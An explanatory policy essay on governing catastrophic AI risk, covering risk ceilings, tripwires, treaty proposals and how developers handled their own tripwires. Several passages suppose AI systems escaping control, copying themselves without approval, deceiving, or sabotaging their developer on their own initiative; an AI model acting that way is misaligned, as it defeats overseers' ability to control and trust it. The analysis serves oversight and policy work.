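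Catastrophes leave no such records. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts cannot assign probabilities to many possible disasters because they have not imagined them. It also warns of the "Lucretius problem", the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. It proposes systematically generating and refining catastrophic scenarios as part of the analysis. This could reduce omissions, but nobody could show that the list of scenarios was complete, and any missing risk is counted as zero in the estimate.

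Experts have to supply the inputs that are not available from tests and records. In a structured exercise, each expert gives a central estimate and a range, and analysts combine the answers. Since a developer benefits from a low result, Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step to different assessors, some from outside the company. An assessor who sees only one step cannot easily steer the total towards the ceiling. Regulators may also have to produce their own estimates.

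The same groups may be good at several steps, in which case multiplying the chances of each step understates the risk, as it does for reactor pumps that share a power supply. Suppose one group in ten is skilled and has a 1 in 2 chance of obtaining the pathogen and the same chance of growing it, while the other nine have a 1 in 18 chance at each step. The average chance at each step is still 1 in 10, but the average chance of completing both is 1 in 36, almost three times the 1 in 100 that multiplying gives.

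A Bayesian network can represent such connections. It is a diagram of causes and effects in which the probability of each step depends on the steps that lead to it, and analysts can update it when new test results arrive. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* explains that large networks are hard to compute and that experts struggle to give accurate probabilities for all the links.

A more systematic method for AI, which Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues published in 2025, adapts probabilistic risk assessment from the nuclear industry. Its inputs are assessors' judgements about four aspects of a system:

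- its capabilities
- its knowledge of particular fields
- its affordances, meaning what its tools and surroundings allow it to do
- the parts of society it could affect

The assessors trace routes from these features to possible harms, then work backwards from the harms to the features that would make them possible. They record their assumptions and use standard scales to keep their ratings consistent. They then produce a report card that places each type of risk in a band instead of giving one probability.

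This method helps find hazards that a developer has overlooked. It is less suited to enforcing a ceiling, because the limit could fall within a band. If assessors placed a model between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 per year, a regulator could not tell whether it met a limit of 1 in 1,000. Raman and colleagues call the method highly useful but warn that relying on it alone could draw attention away from dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

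The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to use "state of the art" methods to estimate and model systemic risks, but does not say which methods qualify. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports that there is no consensus on this. Two developers could therefore reach very different estimates for similar models, and each could claim to have followed the code.

### Why the rule must name a statistic

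In the example of the 10 groups, every input is uncertain. Suppose the experts think there is a 1 in 20 chance that any given input is more than about 6.5 times its central value. If the errors are independent and lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of each input follows a bell curve, the total risk is lognormal too. The true risk is then equally likely to be above or below 1 in 10,000 per year (the median), and there is a 1 in 20 chance that it is above 1 in 100 per year (the 95th percentile).

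The median is ten times better than the ceiling of 1 in 1,000. To find the mean, an analyst first calculates σ, which measures the spread of the logarithm:

σ = ln(100) / 1.645 ≈ 2.8

mean = median × exp(σ²/2) ≈ (1/10,000) × 50 = 1/200

The mean is five times the ceiling, so a rule that refers to the mean would prohibit a model that the same evidence makes legal under a rule that refers to the median. A lognormal curve also includes a few impossible probabilities above 1, but capping them at 1 lowers the mean only to about 1 in 250.

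The two figures differ because the worst possibilities raise the mean much more than the median. If the 95th percentile were 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 100, the median would stay the same. A rule based on the median would therefore ignore most of what the experts feared. In the example, the true risk has about a 1 in 5 chance of exceeding the ceiling, even though the median is well below it.

The mean is the better guide to how many disasters to expect if many similar decisions are made under the same rule. Using it also gives developers a reason to do research. If a developer gathered enough evidence to lower the 95th percentile from 100 times the median to 10 times, the mean would fall to about 1 in 3,750 and the model would pass. But a developer could get the same result by choosing overconfident experts who gave narrow ranges. The mean is also fragile because about 88% of it comes from the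 highest 5% of the distribution, where the experts have the least evidence.

A rule could instead require the 95th percentile to be below the ceiling. With the same spread, the median would then have to be 1 in 100,000, compared with about 1 in 50,000 under a rule based on the mean. This rule is easier to explain because it requires 95% confidence that the risk is tolerable, but it doesn't limit how high the risk could be in the remaining 5% of the distribution. If the 95th percentile is more than about 220 times the median, the mean is higher than the 95th percentile, so a model could pass this test and fail the one based on the mean. For catastrophic harms, a cautious agreement would require both the mean and the 95th percentile to be below the ceiling.

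Raman and colleagues leave a similar choice open for uplift studies. A developer may compare either the average uplift or the upper end of its confidence interval with the threshold. A larger study can reduce the uncertainty about a laboratory task, but no study of volunteers can show how many groups will try to start an epidemic.

### Marginal risk and the rising total

Many developers avoid estimating the total risk and consider only the risk their model adds. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) calls this generally sensible, because a comparison can be meaningful even when the absolute probabilities are unknown. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers safety frameworks especially valuable for risks where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

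The result depends on the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use different ones, comparing a model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model. If the baseline moves with each release, every model can look safe while the total risk rises, as in the earlier example of five successive models that each passed an uplift test. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this outcome if developers move from a baseline without modern AI to one that includes the most dangerous models already available.

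European transport regulators use a comparison that is less prone to this problem. Under a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. Total risk should not rise under this rule when a new train replaces an old one, as it usually does. But a new AI model is often available alongside older ones, so it can increase the total risk even if it is only as dangerous as its predecessor.

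Competitors' models are the most controversial baseline. By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred to this baseline, explicitly or implicitly. OpenAI's framework allowed it to reduce its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm this rigorously and judge that reducing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promised to announce the change and to stay more protective than the other developer.

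The reasoning is that a terrorist who can already use one unprotected model gains little from a second. Williams and colleagues say this holds only if the terrorist knows about the other model, can easily switch to it and gains nothing by combining the two. They doubt the first two conditions and consider the third unlikely. The argument is weaker still for accidents, since more people would use a poorly protected model. For loss of control, if one model has a 1% chance of escaping, a second could almost double the chance that at least one does. The developer also has to judge the abilities and safeguards of a competitor's model from outside, when it may struggle to measure those of its own.

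Defenders of marginal risk can reply that no developer controls the total. A company cannot make a rival withdraw a dangerous model, and it would be unfair to close a careful company because others had used up the world's allowance. There is also no obvious way to calculate each company's share. A commenter on the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* argued that with only three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be just three to ten times lower than the total.

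The post's author disagreed, and imagined three developers with independent probabilities of 80% each. If these are their chances of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does so is 99.2%. Without one of them it would still be 96%, so that developer adds only 3.2 percentage points. Each of the three could truthfully report a small marginal risk even though a catastrophe was almost certain. The difficulty of dividing the total risk among developers is therefore a poor reason not to count it.

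Courts have dealt with a similar problem. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine owner can argue that the worker would have become ill anyway. In some countries, a court would still hold every owner liable for failing to protect the worker. An AI agreement could likewise require each developer to maintain adequate safeguards, whether or not its competitors did.

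Governments, or a body acting for them, could then be responsible for the total risk. They would compare the world's risk with its level at a fixed date, such as 2023, and tighten every developer's limit as the total approached the ceiling. Their estimates would be rough, but errors would not let a developer excuse weak safeguards by pointing to a competitor.

A fixed baseline matters most for open-weight models, because a company can withdraw a closed model if the total risk proves too high, but downloaded copies of an open one remain in use. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* would apply the most demanding checks to releases that exceed the best closed models and lighter checks to releases well below them. This directs effort towards new dangers, but the threshold for the demanding checks rises whenever the best closed models improve. A model that could help a novice make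 a pathogen might need an external audit one year and only a simplified evaluation two years later, although its abilities had not changed. Raman and colleagues call judging an open-weight release against earlier ones a "slippery slope".

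## Capability tripwires in place of probability estimates

Estimates of catastrophic AI risk can span several orders of magnitude, so developers can rarely prove before release that a model meets a risk ceiling. Many proposals therefore base the release decision on capability tripwires, which a laboratory can test.

### The if-then commitment

Holden Karnofsky helped develop this idea in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. He explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute. An if-then commitment has the form "if a model has capability X, safeguard Y must be in place", and the developer delays release or further development until it is. Karnofsky's main example has four parts:

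1. The tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. Karnofsky imagines someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. He suggests that "substantial" could mean more than 10%.
2. An early-warning test shows whether a model is near the tripwire.
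3. There are two safeguards. Determined users must reliably fail to get such advice from the model, and terrorists must be highly unlikely to obtain its weights.
4. A developer that cannot provide the safeguards halts. It does not release the model or even store it, which in practice means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

In the ideal test, novices would try to make a real weapon with the model's help, but nobody can run that test safely. Researchers can instead run an uplift study with a harmless organism. In a cheaper method, a human expert plays the part of a future model and advises novices by chat. Researchers can then use the transcripts to identify the hardest steps and write automated questions about them. Most tests in 2024 were simpler still, such as sets of biology questions, and served mainly to show that a model was far from the tripwire.

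Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, set out criteria for choosing tripwires. There should be a plausible route from the ability to a harm, and the ability might emerge fairly soon. The harm should have a "nontrivial" likelihood of costing more than $100 billion, or a "substantial" likelihood of costing more than $10 billion. The safeguards should also be difficult to build, because developers can add cheap ones as soon as a risk seems plausible. He proposed six candidates:

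- advising a non-expert on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon
- helping a state with moderate resources to deploy far more damaging weapons of this kind
- making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective, for example in votes changed per dollar
- dramatically strengthening the cyber operations of a state with moderate resources
- dramatically speeding up the discovery or use of valuable software vulnerabilities
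- automating or dramatically accelerating AI research.

Karnofsky called the list a sketch and expected further analysis to change it. His criteria quantify the damage but not its likelihood, so they do not set a risk ceiling.

### Deriving a tripwire from a ceiling

Koessler and colleagues connect the two in a three-step proposal:

1. Set a risk ceiling.
2. Use risk models to find the abilities at which a system would exceed the ceiling, and the safeguards that would bring it back under. These abilities become the tripwires.
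3. Decide mainly by the tripwires, because test results are much less uncertain than risk estimates.

Deriving tripwires from a risk ceiling makes them consistent across different threats. If a company chooses its tripwires for cyberattacks and biological weapons separately, it may accept far more risk from one than from the other without noticing. A ceiling fixed in advance also makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk a finished model poses is acceptable.

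Koessler and colleagues do not want the ceiling to settle any decision alone while estimates remain poor. They would let a company keep a tripwire that seems too lax if the ability has large benefits or the estimate is unreliable. Under a hybrid limit, that much discretion would make the ceiling advisory. Koessler and colleagues also suggest a stricter use, in which a company must notify a regulator if an estimate exceeds the ceiling, and the regulator might have a veto.

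*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the second step in more detail. It pairs each "key risk indicator", a measurable sign of danger such as a test score, with a "key control indicator", a measure of how well the safeguards work. A control indicator could be the monthly number of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. For a given ceiling, each level of danger requires a minimum level of control, so any two of the three values (ceiling, danger and control) determine the third.

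An example with invented figures shows how. Suppose that terrorist groups make five attempts a year to start an epidemic. Each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success without the model and a 1% chance with it. The ceiling allows one extra success per 1,000 years, or 0.001 per year. Without safeguards, the model adds:

5 × (0.01 − 0.001) = 0.045 successes per year

This is one every 22 years, or 45 times the ceiling. If the safeguards prevent a share s of these extra successes, the developer needs:

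0.045 × (1 − s) ≤ 0.001, so s ≥ 97.8%

A weaker model might need no safeguards. The tripwire lies where the unprotected model just reaches the ceiling:

5 × rise = 0.001, so rise = 0.0002, or 0.02 percentage points

Safeguards therefore become compulsory once the model raises the chance of success from 0.1% to more than 0.12%. If the number of attempts doubles to ten a year, the safeguards must stop 98.9% of the extra successes, even though the model hasn't changed. A developer whose safeguards still stopped only 97.8% would be at twice the ceiling.

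| Attempts per year | Chance of success with the model | Extra successes per year without safeguards | Share that safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.12% | 0.001 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 0.005 | 80% |
| 5 | 1% | 0.045 | 97.8% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.09 | 98.9% |
| 5 | 10% | 0.495 | 99.8% |

The same calculation shows when a developer must halt. If its best safeguards stop 90% of the extra successes, the model can raise the chance of success by at most 0.2 percentage points, to 0.3%. According to Campos and colleagues, developers have few safeguards against the gravest risks, so often the only way to stay under a ceiling is to limit what the model can do.

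Nobody could measure the tripwire in this example directly. A study would need about 430,000 volunteers in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.12% at the usual 5% significance level. Researchers would have to test a step at which success is more common. Suppose that 5% of groups can do the laboratory work unaided, and that the model does not help with the remaining steps, which have a combined 1 in 50 chance of success. A model then reaches the tripwire when it raises success in the laboratory from 5% to 6%. Detecting that rise would still take about 8,200 volunteers in each arm, so developers are likely to rely on automated tests that are further removed from the harm.

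Experts can help connect such tests to the risk. Campos and colleagues suggest asking them which hacking task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large American company by 10 percentage points. That task becomes part of the test. In a fictional example of a finished pair, a score of 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, triggers a given level of security against theft, to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% per year. The pair is still incomplete, because protecting a model from thieves does not stop a paying customer from using it to attack a company. The developer would need a second control indicator, such as the rate of jailbreaks.

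### When the tripwire stops tracking the risk

A tripwire is a reliable substitute for a ceiling only if four conditions hold. Risk has to rise with the measured ability, the other inputs to the risk model have to stay stable, tests have to reveal what the model can do, and no unmeasured route to harm can account for most of the risk.

A model's skill at fraud could be a poor measure of the risk it poses. Karnofsky points out that early cases of large-scale fraud with AI might lead banks to invest in detection, using the same kind of AI, before the damage becomes severe. Losses could then fall even as later models got better at fraud. A tripwire based on skill at fraud would require increasingly strong safeguards while the risk was falling.

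Doubling the attempts in the example breaks the second condition. Inputs can also improve. Suppose suppliers of synthetic DNA begin to screen their customers, which cuts the combined chance of the remaining steps from 1 in 50 to 1 in 500. The same model would then add 0.0045 successes per year, and its safeguards would need to stop only 77.8% of them. For this reason, Campos and colleagues want developers to watch external indicators, such as how much criminals use language models and what new tools they connect to the models.

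Tests can miss abilities that a better prompt, further training or extra software would bring out. If testers in the example measured a 0.11% chance of success when determined users could reach 1%, the developer would release the model without safeguards, with risk at 45 times the ceiling. Campos and colleagues recommend that testers work at least as hard as likely attackers and repeat the tests after release, because new techniques can make an old model more capable. A test can also overstate an ability if the model memorised similar tasks during training.

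Campos and colleagues give models that can read very long texts as an example of an unmeasured route. A developer may test what a model learned about pathogens in training and find that it knows little, but a user could still paste in scientific papers and have the model explain them. They recommend open-ended testing, in which experts look for dangers outside the expected categories. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most of the 12 companies it assessed scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks.

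More careful testing of the same ability helps only with the third condition. The number of terrorists could double, or a new way to cause harm could emerge, without any change in the model's score. An agreement that relied on tripwires would therefore need to require scheduled reviews of the risk models behind them, even if no developer reported crossing one.

### Safety margins and the two errors

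A developer can make two mistakes about a tripwire. In a missed crossing, the model has the dangerous ability but the developer concludes that it does not. In a false alarm, the developer pays for safeguards or delays a release although the model is harmless. Setting the tripwire lower makes missed crossings rarer and false alarms more common.

Suppose that models become too dangerous at a score of 60 on some test, and that results vary around a model's true ability with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the tripwire is also at 60, a model whose true ability is exactly 60 goes undetected half the time. Adding a safety margin of 10 points, by lowering the tripwire to 50, cuts this to about 2%. But a harmless model with a true ability of 48 then sets off the tripwire about a third of the time, up from less than 1%.

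The right balance depends on what each mistake costs. If a missed crossing would do 100 times as much damage as a false alarm, the developer should act whenever the probability p of a crossing satisfies:

p × 100 > (1 − p) × 1, so p > 1/101, or about 1%

People who disagree about how bad each of the two errors is will want different margins, even if they accept the same test results. Koessler and colleagues say that setting any risk ceiling involves value judgements, including how to balance these errors.

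The margin also has to cover what the model gains between tests and while safeguards are being built. If a model in training gains 2 points a month and the developer tests it every three months, it can gain 6 points before the next test. If the safeguards take another four months to build and training continues, it gains 8 more. With the 10 points for measurement error, the margin comes to 24 points, which puts the tripwire at 36. A developer can leave out the 8 points if it stops training when the model reaches the tripwire or has already built the safeguards. Campos and colleagues recommend building the safeguards in advance. They would have developers do most of their risk analysis before the main training run, and predict from the planned computation which tripwires the model is likely to reach.

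A wide margin can cause expensive false alarms, which can turn people inside a company against the whole policy or encourage them to do as little as possible to satisfy its wording. False alarms can also discourage honest testing. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report that Anthropic gave this as one reason for rewriting its safety policy in 2026. Reaching a higher tripwire would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare a crossing. A state would have the same incentive if its leading company were about to reach a tripwire set by treaty, so the developer's own tests could not be the only evidence.

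### When tests cannot rule out a crossing

In his primer, Karnofsky conceded that probably nobody will ever be able to completely rule out that a model has a tripwire ability. A developer still has to decide what to do with a model that has passed the easy tests.

In his second paper, Karnofsky recommends preparing "limit evals", the hardest tests that developers could in principle run within about a year. In one of them, a model would guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a biological weapon. Researchers can then design cheaper tests for the skills a model would need to pass the limit eval. A model that lacks one of these skills probably lacks the tripwire ability too. A model that passes the limit eval might still be unable to help a real terrorist, but no practical test remains that could show this. Karnofsky argues that the developer should then act as if there is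 a strong possibility that the model has the ability.

Many models will fall between these results because they pass the simpler tests while the limit eval is unfinished or ambiguous. The developer should then put safeguards in place before release, as if the model had crossed the tripwire, because it can remove an unnecessary filter later, whereas an epidemic would be irreversible. It should continue the limit eval and relax the safeguards only if the eval shows that the model has not crossed the tripwire.

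This rule is harder to defend when the required response is a halt. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky's post about Anthropic's revised policy, describes a "grey zone" in which a developer can no longer make a good case that the risk is low but cannot persuade others that it is high. Karnofsky expected companies to stay in this zone for a long time. He also called it a mistake to have imagined a single "risk line" that companies would reach early enough to avoid imposing serious risk but late enough for a campaign for global action to have a realistic chance. He thought a company that stopped alone in the grey zone might appear to be raising a false alarm.

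A treaty that bound the company's competitors would weaken the objection to one company halting alone, though Karnofsky did not think such coordination plausible. The treaty would still have to settle who must prove what. If it required a halt whenever a developer could not show that the risk was low, the halt could begin early and last for years. If it required a halt only when inspectors could show that the risk was high, developers could continue for as long as no one could show whether it was high or low.

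If a model has the ability being tested, further tests of that ability will not get its developer out of the grey zone. Campos and colleagues say the developer then needs positive evidence that the model will not cause harm even though it can, for example from methods that reliably detect deception by examining the model's internal workings. A safety case could present such evidence, but in early 2025 Campos and colleagues knew of no method that provided strong assurance for large language models.

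### Calling for safeguards or marking a ban

When a system crosses a tripwire in the lower tier of a hybrid limit, its developer may proceed only after installing the required safeguards. A tripwire can also mark the start of the upper tier, where a system is unlawful regardless of its safeguards.

OpenAI's 2023 safety framework shows how easily a ban can merge with an if-then commitment. It graded risks as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below, and could continue developing it only if it scored high or below. Both rules used the score after safeguards, so a model with a critical ability could still score at a permitted level if its safeguards were good enough. This makes the second rule an if-then commitment, although it looks like the boundary of a banned tier.

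Analysts can derive a lower-tier tripwire from the risk ceiling, as in the example of the five attempts. A prohibition applies whatever the estimated risk, so it has no such ceiling, and negotiators have to set its boundary by deciding what to forbid and how much warning they need.

Under a ban on systems that can copy themselves to other computers without approval, inspectors who waited for a model to complete all ten steps of the process might find out too late. The agreement could instead require a halt when a model completes seven of the ten steps in a sealed test network. With the ban alone, a model that could complete nine steps would be lawful and subject to no duty of care. The earlier threshold would stop that model, but it would also stop some that would never complete the last three steps.

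A false alarm does more harm at this boundary, because the developer may lose the whole model instead of just having to add a filter. A missed crossing is also worse. To address both problems, an agreement could stop training and bring in inspectors when a model crosses the early mark, but allow the model to be deleted only after a finding that it had the banned ability or was about to acquire it.

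### The conditional AI safety treaty

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, has proposed an international halt of this kind. In *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, first published in TIME, Otto Barten (2024) suggested that states, including at least the United States and China, agree to halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI comes too close to escaping human control. Until then, development could continue, and systems built for a single task, such as climate modelling, would be unaffected.

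Barten and his co-authors gave a fuller version the following year, in the review of treaty proposals by Scholefield and colleagues. The process would work as follows:

1. A compute threshold identifies the models that need scrutiny. Government AI safety institutes set it and revise it.
2. The institutes or other public bodies test these models during development, at intervals the institutes approve. They can examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Accredited private auditors check the developer's security and management.
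3. The institutes may also ask for a safety case showing that the risks stay below quantified levels.
4. If the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the state where it is being developed must ensure that development pauses.

The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, which would close a gap in most of the older regimes. Unlike several of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, it would also give no exemption to an international laboratory, since such a laboratory could lose control of a model just as a company could.

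Barten's proposal leaves the safety institutes to decide where the tripwire lies, because he thinks they know how to test models and are independent of the companies. A commenter objected that the post's headline promised a solution when the institutes would still have to work out the crucial details. Barten changed the headline and agreed that others would have to fill in a lot, including "the crucial question of when to pause". The institutes can reasonably set a technical threshold that needs frequent revision, but it is harder to justify letting them decide how much risk everyone must bear. Governments might also hesitate to sign before they know what could force them to stop.

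The provisions also leave a gap when the institutes cannot determine whether a model poses an unacceptable risk. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose such a risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But they require a pause only if the institutes determine that it does. An undetermined case would fail the first test without triggering a pause, so a final text would have to choose between the two tests.

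Barten did suggest a figure for the ceiling. Developers could continue with general-purpose systems if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% per year, which he described as the threshold society accepts for nuclear reactors. Scholefield and colleagues cite a different nuclear figure, an American goal of keeping the risk of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year. That is five times as high as Barten's figure, and core damage may harm nobody outside the plant if the containment holds, whereas Barten was writing about human extinction. His limit would also apply to each model separately, so the total risk would grow with the number of models.

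With this figure, the treaty's top tier is numerical, and a halt ends once the developer proves the risk is low enough. Negotiators who wanted to forbid some systems permanently would have to add a separate prohibition.

### The risk that a tripwire does not state

A developer that chooses a tripwire and a safeguard also chooses how much risk to accept, whether or not it names a figure. Campos and colleagues object that outsiders cannot see the tolerance companies set this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored all 12 companies below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate. It argues that a stated tolerance also makes it easier to notice when a company weakens its standards.

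Karnofsky suggested that a "substantial" chance of success could mean more than 10%. In the invented example, which has five attempts a year, an unprotected model that gave each group a chance of just under 10% would add almost one successful attack every two years, nearly 500 times the ceiling. Karnofsky recommends a safety margin, so he would expect a developer to act before that point. But a reader who saw only the words "substantial chance" could not tell whether the margin accounted for a difference that large.

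Defenders of tripwires can reply that people who disagree about the probabilities may still agree on a tripwire. Karnofsky presents the if-then commitment as a compromise between those who expect dangerous abilities soon and those who expect them much later or never. The first group expects the commitment to bring important safeguards soon, while the second expects it to require little more than testing. A government that doubted the danger could sign for the same reason, but might be unable to if it first had to endorse a probability estimate.

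This works well when the parties disagree about when an ability will arrive, but less well when they disagree about how much harm it would do. Suppose one government expects a single attempt a year and another expects 50, and both accept the other figures in the example. The first wants safeguards that stop 88.9% of the extra successes, and the second wants 99.8%. If developers can cheaply achieve 99.8%, both governments can sign, though the first will think the rule excessive. If the best available safeguards stop 95%, the first government will want to allow the model's release and the second will want to block it. Leaving the ceiling out of the treaty would only postpone that dispute until a model reached the tripwire, when a company would have a finished product at stake.

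Governments that cannot agree on a ceiling could still publish the assumptions behind each tripwire, including the number of attempts, the chance of success and the share of attempts that safeguards must stop. Anyone could then calculate the risk the tripwire permits. If the governments later raised the tripwire, outsiders could check whether the evidence had changed or the governments had decided to accept more risk.

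## What happened when AI developers reached their tripwires

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The agreement, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (reproduced in the policy database ETO AGORA), also commits them to assess risks before releasing a model and, as appropriate, before and during training. The UK government announced that the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

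The Seoul text lets each company define its thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors. A company can therefore call a risk intolerable without saying how likely the harm is. Most chose capability tripwires. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 countries agreed at the same summit to develop shared thresholds, but the companies wrote theirs first.

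### What the EU code of practice requires

In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers of the most capable models can sign it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. The code covers "systemic" risks, which include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For each of these, a signatory must:

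- define measurable tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached, or justify another criterion if tiers are unsuitable
- explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty
- continue developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

A signatory may add risk estimates to its tiers, but it can satisfy the code with tripwires alone if it can justify them to the EU's AI Office.

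California's law SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. A developer can reduce its risk of being fined by promising less or making vaguer promises.

### How SaferAI rated the companies' promises

In December 2025 the non-profit SaferAI rated the 12 frameworks that companies had published since Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored each one from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria covering how a company identifies, evaluates and treats risks, and how it governs its own decisions. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

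The top scores for setting a risk tolerance were 22% for Meta, 16% for OpenAI and 13% for xAI. Some companies put a number on severity. xAI refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's financial threshold for severe harm is therefore at least a hundred times xAI's. Neither company says what probability of such harm it would accept.

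No company scored above 10% for setting a measurable standard for its protections against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. None showed in advance that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk below a stated tolerance.

SaferAI rated the companies against its own criteria, which come from the risk management framework by Campos and colleagues. Three people who wrote that framework also worked on the rating, and SaferAI had helped G42, which came third, to write its framework. The researchers call their standard aspirational, and they scored only what companies had promised in writing. Companies can fail to keep those promises. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card. Weighting the criteria differently would change the ranking, but the probabilities would still be missing.

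### Five crossings

By the time of the rating, Anthropic and OpenAI had already begun to apply safeguards because of their own tripwires.

| Date | Model | Tripwire | Developer's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction | Could not rule it out |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Meaningfully helping novices to create known biological or chemical threats | No definitive evidence, treated as reached |
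| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | Removing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks | Could not rule it out |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Fully automating the work of a junior AI researcher | Followed the stricter rule without relying on a finding |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help | Reached |

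Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic asked volunteers to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%. The trial scored only written plans, so it could not show whether the volunteers would have succeeded in a laboratory. Anthropic said it had not established that the model had crossed the tripwire, but that it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models.

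Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway. Filters blocked a narrow class of dangerous answers, and more than 100 security measures protected the model's weights. Anthropic's standard required that attackers with realistic resources be "highly unlikely" to consistently obtain help that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. The company did not define "highly unlikely" as a probability.

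OpenAI followed two months later with ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer. The month before, it had announced that its models were approaching the "High" level for biology and described how it would strengthen its safeguards. At launch, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it added conversation monitoring and bans for suspicious accounts as a precaution.

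More than a year of further testing did not settle the question. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still treats the company's most capable public model as High in biology only "precautionarily". OpenAI bases this on four sets of questions about laboratory work, and compares the model's scores with those of human experts:

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
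|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts Astra as above the threshold on three of the four tests. Astra is above it on the third only because OpenAI scores every refusal as a correct answer, as a precaution against mistaking refusal for lack of knowledge. OpenAI also thinks the last two tests may be saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the results to distinguish between them, and may retire both. Without them, Astra would be above the threshold on one of the two remaining tests. OpenAI adds that studies of people working in real laboratories might change its conclusion.

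In February 2026 OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. A model reaches that tripwire if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. OpenAI again acted because it could not rule out that the model had either ability.

Anthropic stopped relying on a finding that a model had reached one of its tripwires, which concerns AI that can do the work of AI researchers. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, it promised to meet this tripwire's reporting standard for every future model more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid depending on "difficult and subjective assessments" of what a model can do. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 therefore considers whether the model might undermine its developer or users on its own initiative, and concludes that the risk is "very low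 but not negligible".

In his post *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) agreed with releasing the model under the existing safeguards but thought Anthropic's process was "breaking down". In a later post, *Claude Opus 5*, he complained that the autonomy tests were fully saturated and that Anthropic was "going on vibes".

### Known and novel weapons

Anthropic now has separate tripwires for known chemical and biological weapons and for novel ones. A novice reproducing a documented pathogen needs different help from an expert designing a new one, which could also be harder to treat or detect. In June 2026 Anthropic said that without safeguards its Claude Mythos 5 model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not reached the tripwire for novel weapons.

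Anthropic assessed its next model, Claude Opus 5, partly by comparing it with Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 says it is no more capable overall than Fable 5. According to thezvi, Anthropic treated Opus 5 as having passed every tripwire it had treated earlier models as passing, but none that Mythos had not reached. This saves work when two models are similar, but any mistake in the older assessment carries over to the new model.

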